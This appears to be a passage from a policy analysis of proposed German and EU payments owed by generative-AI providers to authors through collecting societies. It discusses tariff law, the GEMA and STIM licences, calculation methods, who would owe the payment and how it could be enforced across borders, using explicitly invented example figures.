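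The Act has not made platforms a major source of statutory payments for GEMA, whose statutory remuneration claims of all kinds bring in only about 4% of its income. One reason is that the direct claim does not apply if an author has given the rights to a collecting society. GEMA's composers have done this, and GEMA licenses those rights itself.

A Belgian law goes further than the German one and also gives authors and performers such a claim against streaming services. Subsidiaries of Google, Spotify and Meta have challenged it, as have the three largest record companies. Szpunar advised the Court on this case, *Streamz*, on 19 November 2026. He accepts that a country may separate the right to permit a use from the right to be paid for it, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Advocate General Szpunar examines the compatibility with EU law of Belgian legislation* (2026).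 But he sets limits:

- Rights holders must remain able to permit the use free of charge.
- A platform need not pay for uploads that it has no licence for and has to block.
- Nobody should pay twice for the same use.
- The claim must not prevent licences that cover several EU countries at once.

The opinion does not bind the judges, but it gives an idea of the limits a national output payment would have to respect. Senftleben's compromise should satisfy the first limit, because a composer could leave the collective scheme and license her music for free. Staats's flat-rate payment would have more difficulty meeting it, since the payment would still be due if an author wanted everyone to use her work for free. On double payment, he would rely on his argument that training and output are two different uses. His suggestion that developers might have to conclude licence contracts could also meet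 resistance, because Szpunar insists in the part of the opinion about press publishers that both sides must remain free not to conclude a contract.

### Could Germany act alone?

Senftleben believes there is room for national rules on AI output, including a payment, because EU legislators have regulated the use of works for training but not yet the output. The *Streamz* opinion makes such national rules riskier. If Germany, France and Poland each introduced their own claim, a provider with one licence for the whole EU could still receive three further bills, and would probably argue that they restricted its freedom to offer services across borders. A single EU claim would avoid this problem. EU legislators could also amend the directives behind some of Szpunar's limits, though they would still be bound by the EU treaties and fundamental rights.

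A European scheme could not easily reserve the money for Europeans. Under the Berne Convention, a member country must give authors from other member countries the same copyright protection as its own. If legislators base the payment on copyright, a songwriter in Nashville will probably have the same claim as one in Hamburg. American and British authors could receive a large part of the income, since so much training material is in English. A payment outside copyright might avoid this obligation, but it would remove the usual reason for involving collecting societies.

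In Germany, a payment that did not depend on any use of a work could also raise a constitutional question. The legislature may impose a special levy, a charge on one group outside the tax system, only if that group has a particular responsibility for the purpose of the money. A debt that one private party owes another for using a work is easier to defend. An AI company facing Drexl's claim could argue that all taxpayers should support the creative professions. The government would probably reply that the company is selling what it learned from those professions.

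## How could the amount be set?

Legislators could write the rate for an AI payment into law, as the Bundestag did for video recorders and blank cassettes. Staats would leave the amount to the collecting societies' usual tariff procedure, though he would like legislators to set at least the criteria. He does not name a rate, and neither do Senftleben and de la Durantaye. Under the usual procedure, a society can set its price first and defend it afterwards, so it matters a great deal how quickly someone can correct a price that is too high or too low.

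### From negotiation to judgment

A collecting society that wants money from a whole industry usually starts with the industry's association. The Collecting Societies Act requires the society to offer the association a framework agreement on reasonable terms, unless the association has too few members to make this worthwhile. Members normally get a discount because the association reduces the society's work. In the 2015 agreement on mobile phones, the discount was 20%. Bitkom could negotiate such an agreement for AI providers, but the agreement would bind only the companies that joined it.

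If the talks fail, or if there is no association to negotiate with, the society draws up and publishes its own tariff. The tariff is a demand, and a court can replace it with a lower amount. It carries more weight if many companies have already accepted it, so an early agreement with a few large providers could influence what everyone else has to pay.

Collecting societies can set a tariff years late and still apply it to the past. In April 2026, VG WORT and VG Bild-Kunst's *Abgeltung des Beteiligungsanspruchs nach § 87k UrhG* (2026) set the amount of the share that authors can claim from press publishers' income, with effect from 7 June 2021. Under one of its clauses, this amount does not prejudge future tariffs. The first AI tariff would benefit from a similar clause, since the societies would have to set the amount before anyone knew much about the market.

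Either side can take a dispute over a tariff to the Arbitration Board, whose members are qualified as judges. The Board is supposed to propose a settlement within a year, though the parties can agree to extend the deadline. The proposal becomes binding unless someone objects in time, in which case the dispute can go to court.

Disputes over framework agreements and the device levy go straight to the Munich Higher Regional Court, which can write the terms of a framework agreement itself. The Federal Court of Justice then reviews the decision for errors of law. A dispute between a society and a single user normally starts one level lower, in a regional or local court, so it can pass through three courts after the Board. If legislators didn't change these rules, a case against a single AI provider would probably take this longer route.

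They would also have to make sure that the Board could hear the case. The Board deals with disputes about device levies, framework agreements and the use of protected works. An AI provider could argue that a song does not use an earlier work if nobody can recognise that work in it.

Another gap is that, under a statutory remuneration claim, a provider could go on generating songs and pay nothing until a court had ruled. The duty to pay or deposit the disputed amount protects a society only if the company needs a licence. For device levies, the Board can order a company to provide security. Bitkom's *Evaluation des VGG* (2026) calls for abolishing such security, or at least limiting it to cases with a concrete risk of insolvency or failed enforcement. The societies would probably want the Board to have a broad power to order security from AI providers.

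### €420 million or €3.2 million?

Corint Media, a Berlin society for press publishers and broadcasters, already wants Google, which would also owe the AI payment, to pay for showing extracts from articles. Its predecessor, VG Media, had tried to enforce an earlier German press publishers' right from 2013. In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice held that this right was unenforceable because Germany had not notified the European Commission of the draft law. Publishers lost six years because of this mistake, and a German law on AI output could be subject to the same duty to notify.

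The present right took effect in June 2021. Corint Media demanded €420 million for 2022, and Google offered €3.2 million a year, less than 1% of that. In October 2023, more than two years after the right took effect, they agreed that Google would pay its original offer of €3.2 million a year while the Arbitration Board considered the proper amount.

The two figures were so far apart because there was no accepted way to calculate how much of Google's revenue depends on press articles. Most searches are for things other than news, such as a plumber or tomorrow's weather, and the law requires no payment for very short extracts. An AI payment would raise the same problem, because people use chatbots for recipes, homework and invoices as well as for stories. Legislators could narrow the gap by defining which revenue counts. They could also require a provisional payment, so that the AI company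 does not profit from delay.

### What do sections 38 to 40 require?

The criteria for tariffs are in sections 38 to 40 of the Collecting Societies Act, which is available in English as the *Act on the Management of Copyright and Related Rights by Collecting Societies* (2016). Section 38 contains the duty to set tariffs, but nothing about their level. Section 39 contains the general rules:

- A tariff should normally depend on the financial benefit that the user gains from exploiting the works. Societies may choose another basis if it gives a sufficient indication of that benefit and they can record it at reasonable cost.
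- They must take into account how large a part the protected works play in the whole activity, and the economic value of the society's own services.
- They should consider religious, cultural and social concerns, including youth work.
- They must tell users which criteria they applied.

For example, a dance club makes nearly all its money because people come to dance to music, so a share of its entrance fees is a sensible basis for the charge. A hotel that plays music in its bar earns most of its money from rooms and drinks, so a society can charge it by floor space instead, which is easy to measure and gives a rough idea of how many people hear the songs.

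The rule on financial benefit would be easier to apply to an AI provider, because an accountant can check its revenue. The rule on the part that works play is much harder to apply. A society can count the minutes of music in a television programme, but there is nothing to count in a generated ballad that contains no recognisable song. Legislators would need a fixed assumption, for example that human works account for a certain share of the value of every generated song.

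Section 39 is also poorly suited to this purpose because it bases payment on what the user gains, while the main argument for output remuneration is what creators lose. An AI tool that checks contracts may earn a great deal without taking readers from any novelist, while a free song generator may earn nothing and still take commissions from composers. GEMA (2024) demands in its AI charter that payment take competition with human works into account. A new rule would have to specify how much this competition counts compared with the provider's revenue.

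Section 40 sets special rules for devices and storage media, including a requirement for an empirical study. AI providers sell neither, so it would not apply to them. Legislators could still require a similar study, because somebody will have to find out what people generate with AI.

### What do GEMA and STIM charge?

When the Board or a court judges a new tariff, it looks for comparable prices. The clearest one so far comes from music. GEMA presented its AI licence in September 2024 and was the first society in the world to develop one, according to its *AI and music* (2024).

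GEMA's *Two components* divides the licence into two parts. Under the first, a provider pays 30% of all net income from its model or system. GEMA mentions subscription fees and other revenue from output, so "net income" appears to mean revenue after deductions such as sales tax, not profit. A provider that earns little or nothing owes a minimum fee based on how much output it produces, but GEMA does not give this fee in euros. The second part covers later uses, such as a shop playing a generated song or somebody uploading it to a music platform. For these, GEMA wants at least what it would get for music written by people.

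For example, GEMA would get up to $3 a month from a $10 Suno subscription, or up to 0.6 cents for each of the 500 pieces the subscription allows. If GEMA set its minimum fee at 0.6 cents, a free user who made ten pieces a day would cost Suno $1.80 a month. That would give Suno a strong reason to offer fewer free pieces. GEMA would probably welcome this, since free songs compete with its members' work just as much as paid ones do.

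A payment on output would probably have to be lower than 30%, because GEMA's licence also permits training on its repertoire and GEMA covers only one field. Output remuneration would only compensate rights holders for what happens after training. If GVL, VG Wort and VG Bild-Kunst each asked for 30% of a chatbot's revenue as well, the total would be 120%. The societies would have to agree on a joint rate, or each would have to limit its demand to the revenue from its own field.

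The 30% is also only what GEMA asks for. A price that a provider has agreed to pay is better evidence of what the rights are worth. STIM, the Swedish society for songwriters and music publishers, introduced its own AI licence in September 2025, with the Stockholm start-up Songfox as its first customer. STIM charges licence fees and a share of revenue. It also requires the use of technology from Sureel that is meant to trace generated music back to the songs that influenced it. If the tracing works, STIM can link payments to particular songs, which is not possible with a flat-rate payment alone. But a small start-up's contract is weak evidence of what Google would agree to pay.

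### Four ways to calculate the payment

A tariff could be based on an AI company's revenue, users or output, or it could be a fixed sum. Each method gives companies a reason to change how they sell their services.

| Basis | Data needed | What it favours | How a provider could avoid it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of revenue | Income from customers in the EU, separated by service | Free and cheap services | Give AI away with another product, or book the income elsewhere |
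| Fee per user | Active users in each country | Services with few but heavy users | Let people share accounts or use the service without one |
| Fee per output | Number and type of generated pieces | Long pieces and few drafts | Combine several pieces into one, or let customers run the model themselves |
| Fixed sum | Market shares, if several providers split the bill | Companies that grow quickly | Stay below the size at which payment begins |

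Staats and de la Durantaye both prefer a share of revenue, but they would apply it to different companies. Staats suggests a percentage of what the deployer earns from the output. This is simple for an agency that sells a generated jingle for €2,000. But a bakery that prints a generated poem on its bags earns its money from bread, and nobody can say how much the poem added to sales. Thousands of small businesses would have to estimate this.

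De la Durantaye would instead charge AI companies, which are far fewer and already know what their customers pay. Her approach is harder to apply when a company sells an AI assistant as part of an office package. If the package costs €15 with the assistant and €12 without it, the €3 difference is a reasonable estimate of the assistant's price. Once the company stops selling the cheaper version, there is no second price to compare, and the law would need a rule for splitting the package price.

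A revenue share could also count the same revenue twice. A start-up may pay €4 for access to a large company's model and charge its own customer €10 for a writing app. If both companies paid 5% of their revenue, they would owe 70 cents in total on a product that sells for €10. One solution is to charge only the company that sells to the final customer. Another is to let the start-up deduct what it paid for the model, much as businesses do with value added tax.

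A fee per user would bring in money from free services, and the number of users is hard to dispute. But the fee would be the same for a student who asks for one poem a year as for an agency that generates a thousand pictures a day. Companies also let software agents use models without a person operating them, so the number of users may become a less and less reliable measure of output.

The fee per output comes closest to the idea behind the German proposal, since payment would be due when the system generates something, but it is also the hardest to define. Suno makes two recordings for each request, and most people keep at most one. A novelist's AI assistant may write a chapter twenty times before the novelist is satisfied. If the fee covers every draft, the provider pays mainly for material that nobody reads, but if it covers only what people publish, the provider doesn't know how much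 it owes. A fee of one cent may also be reasonable today but excessive in three years if the price of generating a song falls by 90%.

Germany already uses a fixed sum for library loans. This works because only the federal and state governments pay, and they do not compete with each other. AI companies would need a formula for dividing the sum, because a share that suited Google would ruin a start-up. The obvious formula is market share by revenue. GEMA objects to lump sums for training data because it considers a single payment "not nearly sufficient" given the revenue that AI can generate later. An annual sum with regular increases would answer part of this objection, but rights holders would still bear the risk that the market grew faster than expected.

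A share of revenue with a low minimum seems the most workable option. It fits section 39, it rises and falls with the market, and it relies on figures that companies need for their accounts anyway. The minimum would stop providers from paying nothing for popular free services. It should apply only above a certain size, because otherwise a student who puts a poetry generator online would need to register with a collecting society.

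### Which output competes with human work?

All of these methods except the fixed sum require deciding which output counts. The German proposal reportedly counts output that competes with human work, while Senftleben asks whether the output would be original enough for copyright if a person had made it.

A clear advantage is that courts have decades of experience with this question. They require little originality, particularly for music. They ask whether the maker had room for creative choices and used it, and quality and artistic ambition do not matter. But competition plays no part in Senftleben's test, and the two tests can lead to different results.

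| Output | Would it be protected if a person had made it? | Does it replace paid human work? |
|---|---|---|
| Song | Almost always | Yes in a shop's playlist, probably not at a birthday party |
| Advertising text | A brochure often, a short slogan rarely | Usually |
| News summary | Often, for its wording but not for the facts | It can cost a newspaper readers |
| Program code | Often, unless the task leaves little choice | Often, but mostly the work of programmers |
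| Private letter | A personal one may be | Almost never |

Songs are the easiest case, which is one reason the debate so often returns to Suno. Advertising shows a weakness of Senftleben's test. A copywriter may spend two days on a four-word slogan, and the client may pay well for it. If an AI system writes the slogan, the copywriter loses the commission, but under the test the provider owes nothing because four words are usually too few for copyright, even though it would owe payment for an AI-generated brochure.

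The private letter is the opposite case. A widower who asks a chatbot to help him thank his wife's nurses may get a moving and quite original letter that nobody would have paid a writer for. The provider would still owe a payment under Senftleben's test, but not under a strict competition test. The payment can be defended because the system learned to write such letters from human authors, but that is a reason to pay for the use of their work and has little to do with competition.

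If a chatbot's news summary repeats an article's wording, the press publishers' right may already require payment. An output payment on the same summary would then need a rule against charging twice. Press reports of the German paper do not mention such a rule.

Whether program code counts matters most for the total. Cornelißen points out that this decides whether the payment mainly affects marketing and design teams or software development as well. Copyright law protects computer programs as literary works, so much generated code would pass Senftleben's test, although he speaks of literary and artistic content and may not have programs in mind. None of the four main German societies specialises in programmers' rights, so if code counted, a payment for replacing programmers could go to novelists and composers. Leaving code out would avoid this and spare companies whose AI tools have little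 to do with the arts.

Legislators could instead list what they want to exempt, such as code, medical diagnoses, spreadsheets and translations of instruction manuals. A list is crude, but companies could read it and know what they owe, without waiting years for the courts to interpret a general phrase such as "competing content".

### Could samples replace individual checks?

Neither a judge nor a provider could examine millions of generated texts a day for originality, and Senftleben does not explain how to apply his test on this scale. The obvious solution is to examine a small sample and use it to estimate the rest.

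A study might have an independent institute draw 10,000 outputs at random from one month of a chatbot's use in the EU. Two trained readers would follow a written guide to sort each output into categories such as story, advertising text, code or private letter, and a third would decide when they disagreed. If 4,000 of the outputs fell into the categories that count, the true share would very likely be between 39% and 41%. Even a sample of 1,000 would bring the estimate within about three percentage points.

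The guide is therefore harder to settle than the arithmetic. Changing it could move the result much further than any sampling error. If code makes up a quarter of the outputs, including it moves the share by 25 percentage points. The parties would fight over the guide, as they have for years over what a survey of private copying should count.

The study would also have to weight the outputs by their value. A chatbot may write a thousand short emails for every film clip it generates, but a customer may have bought the subscription for the clips. If clips are 1% of outputs and 30% of revenue, a count of outputs would give film authors far too little. The provider's records of computing costs could help, since a clip takes much more computing power than an email. Costs differ from revenue, but they are closer to it than a simple count is.

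Privacy is a serious obstacle. People tell chatbots about illnesses and divorces, and they would not expect an institute hired for a copyright study to read these conversations. The provider could sort the outputs automatically on its own servers and pass on only the totals. An auditor would then have to test the sorting program, because the provider would pay less whenever the program misclassified a poem as an email.

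A survey could ask users whether, without AI, they would have hired someone, bought a stock photograph, written the text themselves or gone without. A sample of outputs cannot show this. Only users who would otherwise have paid for human work have reduced anyone's income. Users' answers would be guesses, though, and a company that has just dismissed its illustrator may not want to say so.

Single-purpose services need no such study. Suno generates only music, so a law could treat all its revenue as relevant. For general chatbots, a regulation could set a percentage every three years, based on the latest study. Providers with unusual customers could try to prove that their percentage should be lower. This would be less exact than studying every company separately, but the societies could send bills while the next study was under way.

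### An example with invented numbers

Suppose an AI company earns €1 billion a year from customers in the EU. A study attributes 40% of this revenue to output that competes with human work, and the tariff is 5%. The company would owe 5% of €400 million, or €20 million. The revenue, percentage share and tariff are all invented, and the payment changes in proportion to each.

| What changes | Calculation | Payment |
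|---|---|---|
| Nothing | €1 billion × 40% × 5% | €20 million |
| Only music and images count | €1 billion × 10% × 5% | €5 million |
| Code counts as well | €1 billion × 80% × 5% | €40 million |
| The Arbitration Board lowers the rate to 1% | €1 billion × 40% × 1% | €4 million |
| The societies obtain GEMA's 30% | €1 billion × 40% × 30% | €120 million |
| Three quarters of the revenue counts as office software | €250 million × 40% × 5% | €5 million |

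The company would owe €1 million if it won on both the rate and which content counts as competing, and €240 million if the societies won on both. This gap is even wider than the one between Corint Media and Google, although both sides would agree on the company's total revenue. Either side could gain more from a favourable definition of competing content than from months of haggling over a percentage point.

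A total of €20 million would give each author little. Germany has a little less than a fifth of the EU's population, so its share might be €3.7 million. If all of that went to the authors and publishers entitled to payments from VG Wort, each would get about €10 before costs, and composers and illustrators would get nothing. Paying each of those authors and publishers €300 a year on the same terms would require AI companies to have combined EU revenue of about €30 billion. Replacing lost commissions would require a much higher rate, or a much larger market, than the starting example assumes.

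### Would users pay in the end?

In the starting example, the payment comes to 2% of revenue. If the company passed on all of it, a subscription of €20 a month would rise by 40 cents. Few customers would cancel over that or hire a human writer instead. If a service that makes only music owed GEMA's 30%, it would have to raise a €10 subscription to about €14.30 to keep €10, because it would owe 30% of the higher price too.

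How much customers pay also depends on the method. A fee per output makes every additional song more expensive for the provider, which can respond by raising the price or reducing the number of songs in a subscription. A fixed annual sum does not change the cost of the next song, so the provider has less reason to raise the price in the short run. A fee per user would affect free services most, because they have no price to raise. The provider would have to show more advertising, limit free use or cover the fee itself.

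Competition limits price increases if some companies do not pay. A designer can download an open model and generate pictures on her own computer without a subscription, and perhaps no company would owe the payment. If all the large providers owe the same percentage, they can more easily raise their prices together.

At 30%, the government's warning about more expensive AI would be justified for music services. But it is reasonable for some users to pay more. An agency that saves €2,000 by generating a jingle can afford a few cents for the people whose music made the jingle possible. The extra cost is harder to justify for someone who uses the same chatbot only to practise French verbs, and a single percentage on all subscriptions would charge both.

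## How could the money be collected from AI providers?

A lawyer may use a writing tool that is sold by one company, built into a second company's software and powered by a third company's model. Legislators have to decide which of them owes the money before a collecting society can send a bill. Press reports of the German paper leave it unclear who would pay. Schwarzkopp refers to providers of generative AI services, while a post by tagesschau, a German television news programme, refers to providers whose models produce competing content. The difference matters for a start-up that rents a model, but not for Suno, which runs its own.

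### Who owes the money?

The German proposal names providers, Staats would charge professional deployers, and Drexl would charge both if they act commercially.

| Case | Reported German terms | Staats | Drexl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subscription chatbot | The chatbot company | Businesses that use it | The chatbot company and businesses that use it |
| Writing app built on another company's model | The app company, the model company or both | Businesses that use the app | Both companies and businesses that use the app |
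| AI function in office software | The software company, the model company or both | Businesses whose staff use it | Both companies and these businesses |
| Open-weight image model on a design studio's own server | Unclear | The studio | The studio, and the developer if it acts commercially |

A chatbot company is much easier to bill than its business customers because it is easy to find and has one set of accounts. Germany has more than three million businesses, so if one in ten used generative AI, the societies would need to find over 300,000 of them. GEMA's inspectors can hear when a pub plays music, but they couldn't tell from outside whether a tax adviser writes newsletters with a chatbot.

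Staats also wants to exempt the end user of the output from payment. But the tax adviser is both the end user and a professional deployer, so a law would have to define more clearly who pays. It could keep Staats's exemption for private use by charging the chatbot company only for business accounts, which it often sells separately. Some self-employed people would avoid the charge by using a private account, but the societies would have far fewer bills to send.

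The writing app is a harder case because each company has only part of the information a collecting society needs. The model company can count requests from the app but may not know where the app's users live or what they pay. The app company knows both, but there may be thousands of such companies, and some will close before they are billed. One solution is to adapt the device levy's rule for dealers, so that the app company would owe the money unless the model company had already paid.

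A business may become a deployer without choosing to, because an update can add an AI function to its office software. Some employees may use the function while others never notice it, and under Staats's plan the employer would have to find out who uses it. Under German copyright law, if someone copies a work on behalf of a school or library, only the institution owes the payment. A similar rule would at least protect employees from personal bills. The software company could count how often people use the function without reading their documents, which is another reason to charge the company instead of the employer.

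Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it without contacting its developer. If a design studio in Hamburg does this, no company sells it a service and the developer may earn nothing. Under the AI Act, a business that puts a system into service under its own name for its own use can count as a provider. The studio might therefore be a provider of an AI system, but it would hardly be providing an AI service. Staats's choice of debtor works better here, because the studio uses the system professionally and would clearly owe the money.

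A collecting society would struggle to find the studio because it cannot see what runs on a private server, just as GEMA could not see who was using a tape recorder. It could ask for a levy on powerful graphics cards, but gamers and climate researchers buy them too. A charge on companies that rent out servers would also affect unrelated users, since these companies often do not know what their customers run. Relying on professional users to declare their own use would miss many of them, though this may be acceptable while the payment is low. A studio with a €20 subscription would not run its own server to save 40 cents a month, but an agency that spends €100,000 a year on generated video might do so to avoid a 30% charge.

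The company that sells or offers the service to the final user is therefore the most practical debtor. Deployers would pay only if they ran a model themselves and exceeded a minimum size. This is close to the German terms but borrows from Staats for the one case those terms do not clearly cover. Drexl's broader choice of debtors would also work if the law stated that one payment released everyone else in the chain from paying.

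### What can societies demand today?

The Collecting Societies Act (VGG) and the Copyright Act already contain most of the tools a society would need, but lawmakers wrote many of them for particular uses.

| Tool | Where it applies now | Change needed for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Information from users (section 41 VGG) | Licences and claims against upload platforms | Add the new claim |
| Reports, audits and double rates (sections 54e and 54f Copyright Act) | Devices and storage media | Write a similar rule for AI revenue |
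| Presumption when asking for information (section 48 VGG) | Information that only a society may demand | None, if the new law reserves the demand to societies |
| Presumption when asking for payment (section 49 VGG) | Claims under seven listed provisions | Add the new claim |
| Deposit of a disputed sum (section 37 VGG) | Licences | Require provisional payment |
| Security (section 107 VGG) | Devices and storage media | Extend it to AI providers |

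Section 41 requires users to give a society the information it needs to collect or distribute money, unless this would take disproportionate effort. AI companies would probably rely on that exception if a society asked them to sort millions of outputs into stories, letters and code. A new law should therefore list the data AI companies must report, such as revenue, active users and country, and leave the sorting to a separate study.

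A society also needs a way to check the figures. Under Section 54f of the Copyright Act, reproduced on gesetze.legal, a society with reasonable doubts about a device importer's report can demand to see the relevant parts of the company's books, a rule borrowed from the art trade. The importer may show them to an auditor instead, and it pays for the audit if the report was wrong. The auditor option would suit AI companies, which would not want GEMA's staff reading their contracts.

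The double rate for false reports would need more care. Doubling the payment would be a fair deterrent if an AI company hid half of its German revenue, but harsh if the company had reported all its revenue and believed in good faith that computer code did not count. The penalty should apply to misstated facts, not to legal arguments that fail. A framework agreement could settle such details, because its terms take priority over the statutory rules for devices, according to the ZPÜ's *Customers & Obligations*.

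Confidentiality also matters because GEMA would learn how much Suno earned in Germany while negotiating AI licences with companies like Suno. For the device levy, societies may use the reported information only to enforce their claims. Without the same restriction, AI companies would have good reason to report as little as possible.

#### The right to speak for everyone

To sue Suno, GEMA had to document its rights in each song. LG München I records GEMA's supplementary agreements with its members and a further authorisation from two co-authors, Marian Gold and Bernhard Lloyd, given in February and March 2026, when the case was well under way.

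Sections 48 and 49 remove this work for certain claims. Under section 48, if only a society may demand certain information, the courts presume that it acts for all rights holders. Section 49 creates the same presumption for payment, but only for the claims it lists, which include library loans and the device levy. When the Bundestag created the claims against upload platforms in 2021, it added them to section 41 but not to section 49. The same could happen to a claim for AI payment if legislators forgot to add it to section 49.

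The presumption has two conditions. First, if several societies are entitled to a payment, they must all claim it together, so one society that held out for a better share could weaken the position of the others. Second, a society that collects money for people it does not represent must protect the payer from their claims. For example, Suno would not have to pay a second time if a songwriter who had never joined GEMA sent it a bill.

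Such a presumption is hard to reconcile with the German condition of free release. A society would be acting for all rights holders, including some who had objected and signed their own licences. Suno could argue that it already pays Warner Music and should not pay a society for the same catalogue. Legislators could exclude objectors from the presumption, but the societies would then need a reliable list of them. Legislators could instead set a lower rate from the start, assuming that part of the repertoire is licensed elsewhere.

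Initiative Urheberrecht also calls for a presumption and for a right for associations to sue. It probably means a presumption that a developer used a work, because the call is part of its demand that training require permission. That would help an author who wants to stop a developer. The presumption about representation is more useful for a flat payment, which requires no proof of use.

#### Money during a dispute

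In device cases, the Arbitration Board can order security only if the society asks for it and the importer has not already paid a reasonable part. The society can enforce the order only if the Munich Higher Regional Court allows it. If the order was unjustified from the beginning, the society must compensate the company for the damage.

These safeguards would also work for AI companies, but security only protects a society against a debtor that later cannot pay. It gives authors no money in the meantime. The Board can also propose a provisional settlement that lasts until its proceedings end, and this is not limited to devices, but a company can block the settlement by objecting within a month. A new law would therefore need to make provisional payments compulsory, perhaps at a low rate set by legislators.

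### How can societies reach providers outside the EU?

Many large American companies serve European customers through a company in Ireland, which makes them fairly easy to pursue in court. A society that wins in Germany can enforce the judgment in Ireland without a new trial, and it can often sue in its home country. In 2016, later in Austro-Mechana's dispute with Amazon, the EU's Court of Justice treated an unpaid private-copying levy as a matter of tort, or civil wrong. This allowed Austro-Mechana to sue where the harm had occurred, even though its opponents were in other EU countries.

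The reasoning may not apply to every version of an AI payment. Staats would compensate authors for a use of their works, so a court could identify harm in Germany. Drexl's claim does not depend on any use, so a defendant could argue that it had harmed nobody. EU legislators could avoid the problem by stating which courts have jurisdiction.

A provider with no European company is harder to collect from. A German court may rule against it, but an American court would have to recognise the judgment before a society could seize money in the United States. Some of the provider's money may be in Germany, for instance if a German company owes it subscription fees.

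The money could also be collected through app stores. For value added tax (VAT), EU law normally treats an app store as the seller of the digital services that customers buy through it, so the store pays the tax. Legislators could apply the same rule to an AI payment, which would let the societies bill Apple for subscriptions to a foreign song generator. This would not reach a service that sells only through its own website and takes payment in cryptocurrency, but few ordinary customers would use such a service.

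#### A representative in the EU

Under the AI Act, a provider outside the EU must appoint a representative in the EU before it offers a general-purpose AI model there. The representative keeps the technical documents and responds to the authorities. It does not have to accept bills from collecting societies and is not liable for paying them. Developers of free, open-source models need no representative unless the model poses a systemic risk.

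Legislators could extend the role of representatives in two ways. They could let representatives accept bills and court papers, so that a provider could not delay a case by being hard to reach. Making representatives liable for the payment would be more effective but also more expensive, because a small firm in Dublin, for example, would not guarantee a Chinese company's debts for a modest annual fee and would ask for security first. The EU's Digital Services Act already allows authorities to hold representatives of online services liable for breaches of that act.

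The proposed duty to prove compliance with EU copyright law might put stronger pressure on providers to pay. If the proof had to include a receipt from a collecting society, a provider that did not pay would risk losing access to the European market. The reported terms do not include this requirement. It would also give societies a lot of power in a dispute over the rate, so a provider that had paid the undisputed part and given security for the rest should receive a receipt too.

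#### Where is the output?

A payment also needs a rule for deciding which revenue is European. A rule based on sales would count what a provider earns from customers in the EU. Companies already have much of this information, because VAT rules for digital services sold to consumers require them to establish where each customer lives, using evidence such as the billing address, bank details or the location of the internet connection. A collecting society could ask for the same sales totals that are used for VAT.

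A rule based on where subscriptions are sold would miss free users, and it can assign business revenue to the wrong country. Suppose a car maker buys 10,000 chatbot subscriptions through its Dublin office, but 8,000 of the employees who use them work in Germany. The sales rule would assign all the revenue to Ireland. A rule based on the user's location would assign 80% to Germany, but the provider would need to record where people use the service. Staff who travel or connect through a private network would distort the figures.

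Drexl would base the claim on making AI output possible in Germany, which is closer to the second rule. Hubig's argument, as Cornelißen reports it, is that EU law governs generation in the EU. This would fit the second rule only if "generation" were taken to happen where the user receives the output. For an EU-wide payment, it is simplest to use sales for paid services and user numbers for free ones. Errors in dividing sales or users between Germany and Ireland would then affect how countries share the money but not how much the provider owes.

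### One bill or a hundred?

If four societies in each of the 27 member states billed separately, a provider would receive 108 bills. Google could manage that, but a start-up with ten employees could not. Each society would also need to understand the provider's accounts, repeating the others' work.

One lead society in each country would reduce the number to 27. In Germany, this could be a joint body like the ZPÜ or a single society with a mandate from the others. Under such a mandate, the Collecting Societies Act already prohibits the lead society from treating the other societies' rights holders worse than its own, and requires the other societies' consent for any deductions beyond its costs. But the lead societies could still interpret the same revenue differently.

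A joint European body could collect the money once and pass it on to each country. Under a similar EU system for VAT, a company outside the EU can register in one member state, file a single return that lists its digital sales to consumers by country, and pay the whole amount there. That state then sends the others their shares. The system shows that one office can handle revenue figures for the entire EU, although tax authorities have stronger powers to check those figures than collecting societies do.

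#### What joint music licensing shows

Directive 2014/26/EU created rules for societies that license online music in several countries at once. It encourages societies to combine their repertoires so that a streaming service does not have to negotiate with each national society before it opens in Europe. Germany put these rules in a separate part of its Collecting Societies Act.

Under these rules, a society must be able to identify each musical work and who owns which part of it in each country. It must accept electronic reports from the service and bill it without delay, listing the works and their actual uses as far as the reports allow. If it already offers such licences for another society, it must do the same for any other society that asks, on the same conditions as for its own music. A small Slovenian society therefore doesn't need to build its own system to reach Spotify.

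GEMA, the British society PRS for Music and Sweden's STIM own ICE, a joint venture that licenses music to online services and processes their reports. The European Commission approved it in 2015, after the three societies promised to offer important services to other societies on fair terms. ICE shows that societies from different countries can share a database and send joint bills for enormous numbers of small uses.

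Streaming services still have to deal with several licensors, however. Other societies and groups license their own repertoires, and some large music publishers license part of their rights through separate arrangements. A song with three writers can therefore appear on three bills. If the licensors' databases don't match, their claims to the song may add up to more than 100%, and somebody has to correct the data before everyone gets paid.

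Collecting an AI payment would not require most of the matching that ICE does, because a bill based on revenue does not need to name any songs. But the joint body would have to bring together societies for texts, images, films and recordings, while ICE deals only with musical works. The directive's rules for online music do not cover these other fields, and they concern licences that a society may negotiate freely, not a payment that the law requires. ICE is good evidence that the technical work is possible, but weaker evidence that a hundred societies with different interests would agree on one bill.

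German law could complicate a joint body, because a society from another EU country needs the German Patent and Trade Mark Office's permission to enforce the claims listed in section 49. If the Bundestag added the AI payment to that list, French and Polish societies would need this permission to collect it in Germany. A company they owned jointly would need its own permission unless all the societies that owned it already had permission. An EU law could solve this by recognising a permit from any member state.

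#### How to avoid charging twice

Under the device levy, a seller may have to pay in a second country and seek a refund in the first. An AI law could avoid this by assigning each euro of revenue to one country from the start. If two countries still claimed the same euro, the provider would pay once into a common account and the societies would settle the dispute between themselves. The burden would then fall on the societies that disagree, and the provider would have no reason to withhold the money.

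A provider also needs protection if a society and a publisher both charge for the same works. A joint body could publish a list of the direct licences that reduce its claim, without revealing their prices. Such a list would be useful in court because Szpunar advised that nobody should pay twice for the same use. The companies would have to report their licences, which no existing rule requires.

### From a revenue report to a society's account

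Suppose the payment starts in 2032, and the invented company with €1 billion in annual EU revenue earns €185 million of it in Germany. Its payment for Germany would take the following route:

1. **The company registers.** No rule exists for AI. For devices, the German societies have to name a joint office that receives reports.
2. **It divides its revenue by country.** VAT rules help with consumers who pay. No rule covers free users or an AI function in a software package.
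3. **It reports the €185 million.** No rule obliges it to do this, because section 41 does not yet cover the claim.
4. **The collecting body calculates the payment.** If 40% of the revenue counts and the tariff is 5%, the company owes €3.7 million. Societies already have a duty to set tariffs, but no rule determines either percentage.
5. **The body sends a bill.** No rule decides which body this is or presumes that it acts for all rights holders.
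6. **The company disputes the rate.** It accepts 1% and transfers €740,000. No rule secures the other €2.96 million.
7. **An auditor checks the report.** No rule gives the body access to the company's books.
8. **The Arbitration Board or a court decides.** The procedure exists, but legislators would have to make sure that it covers AI output.
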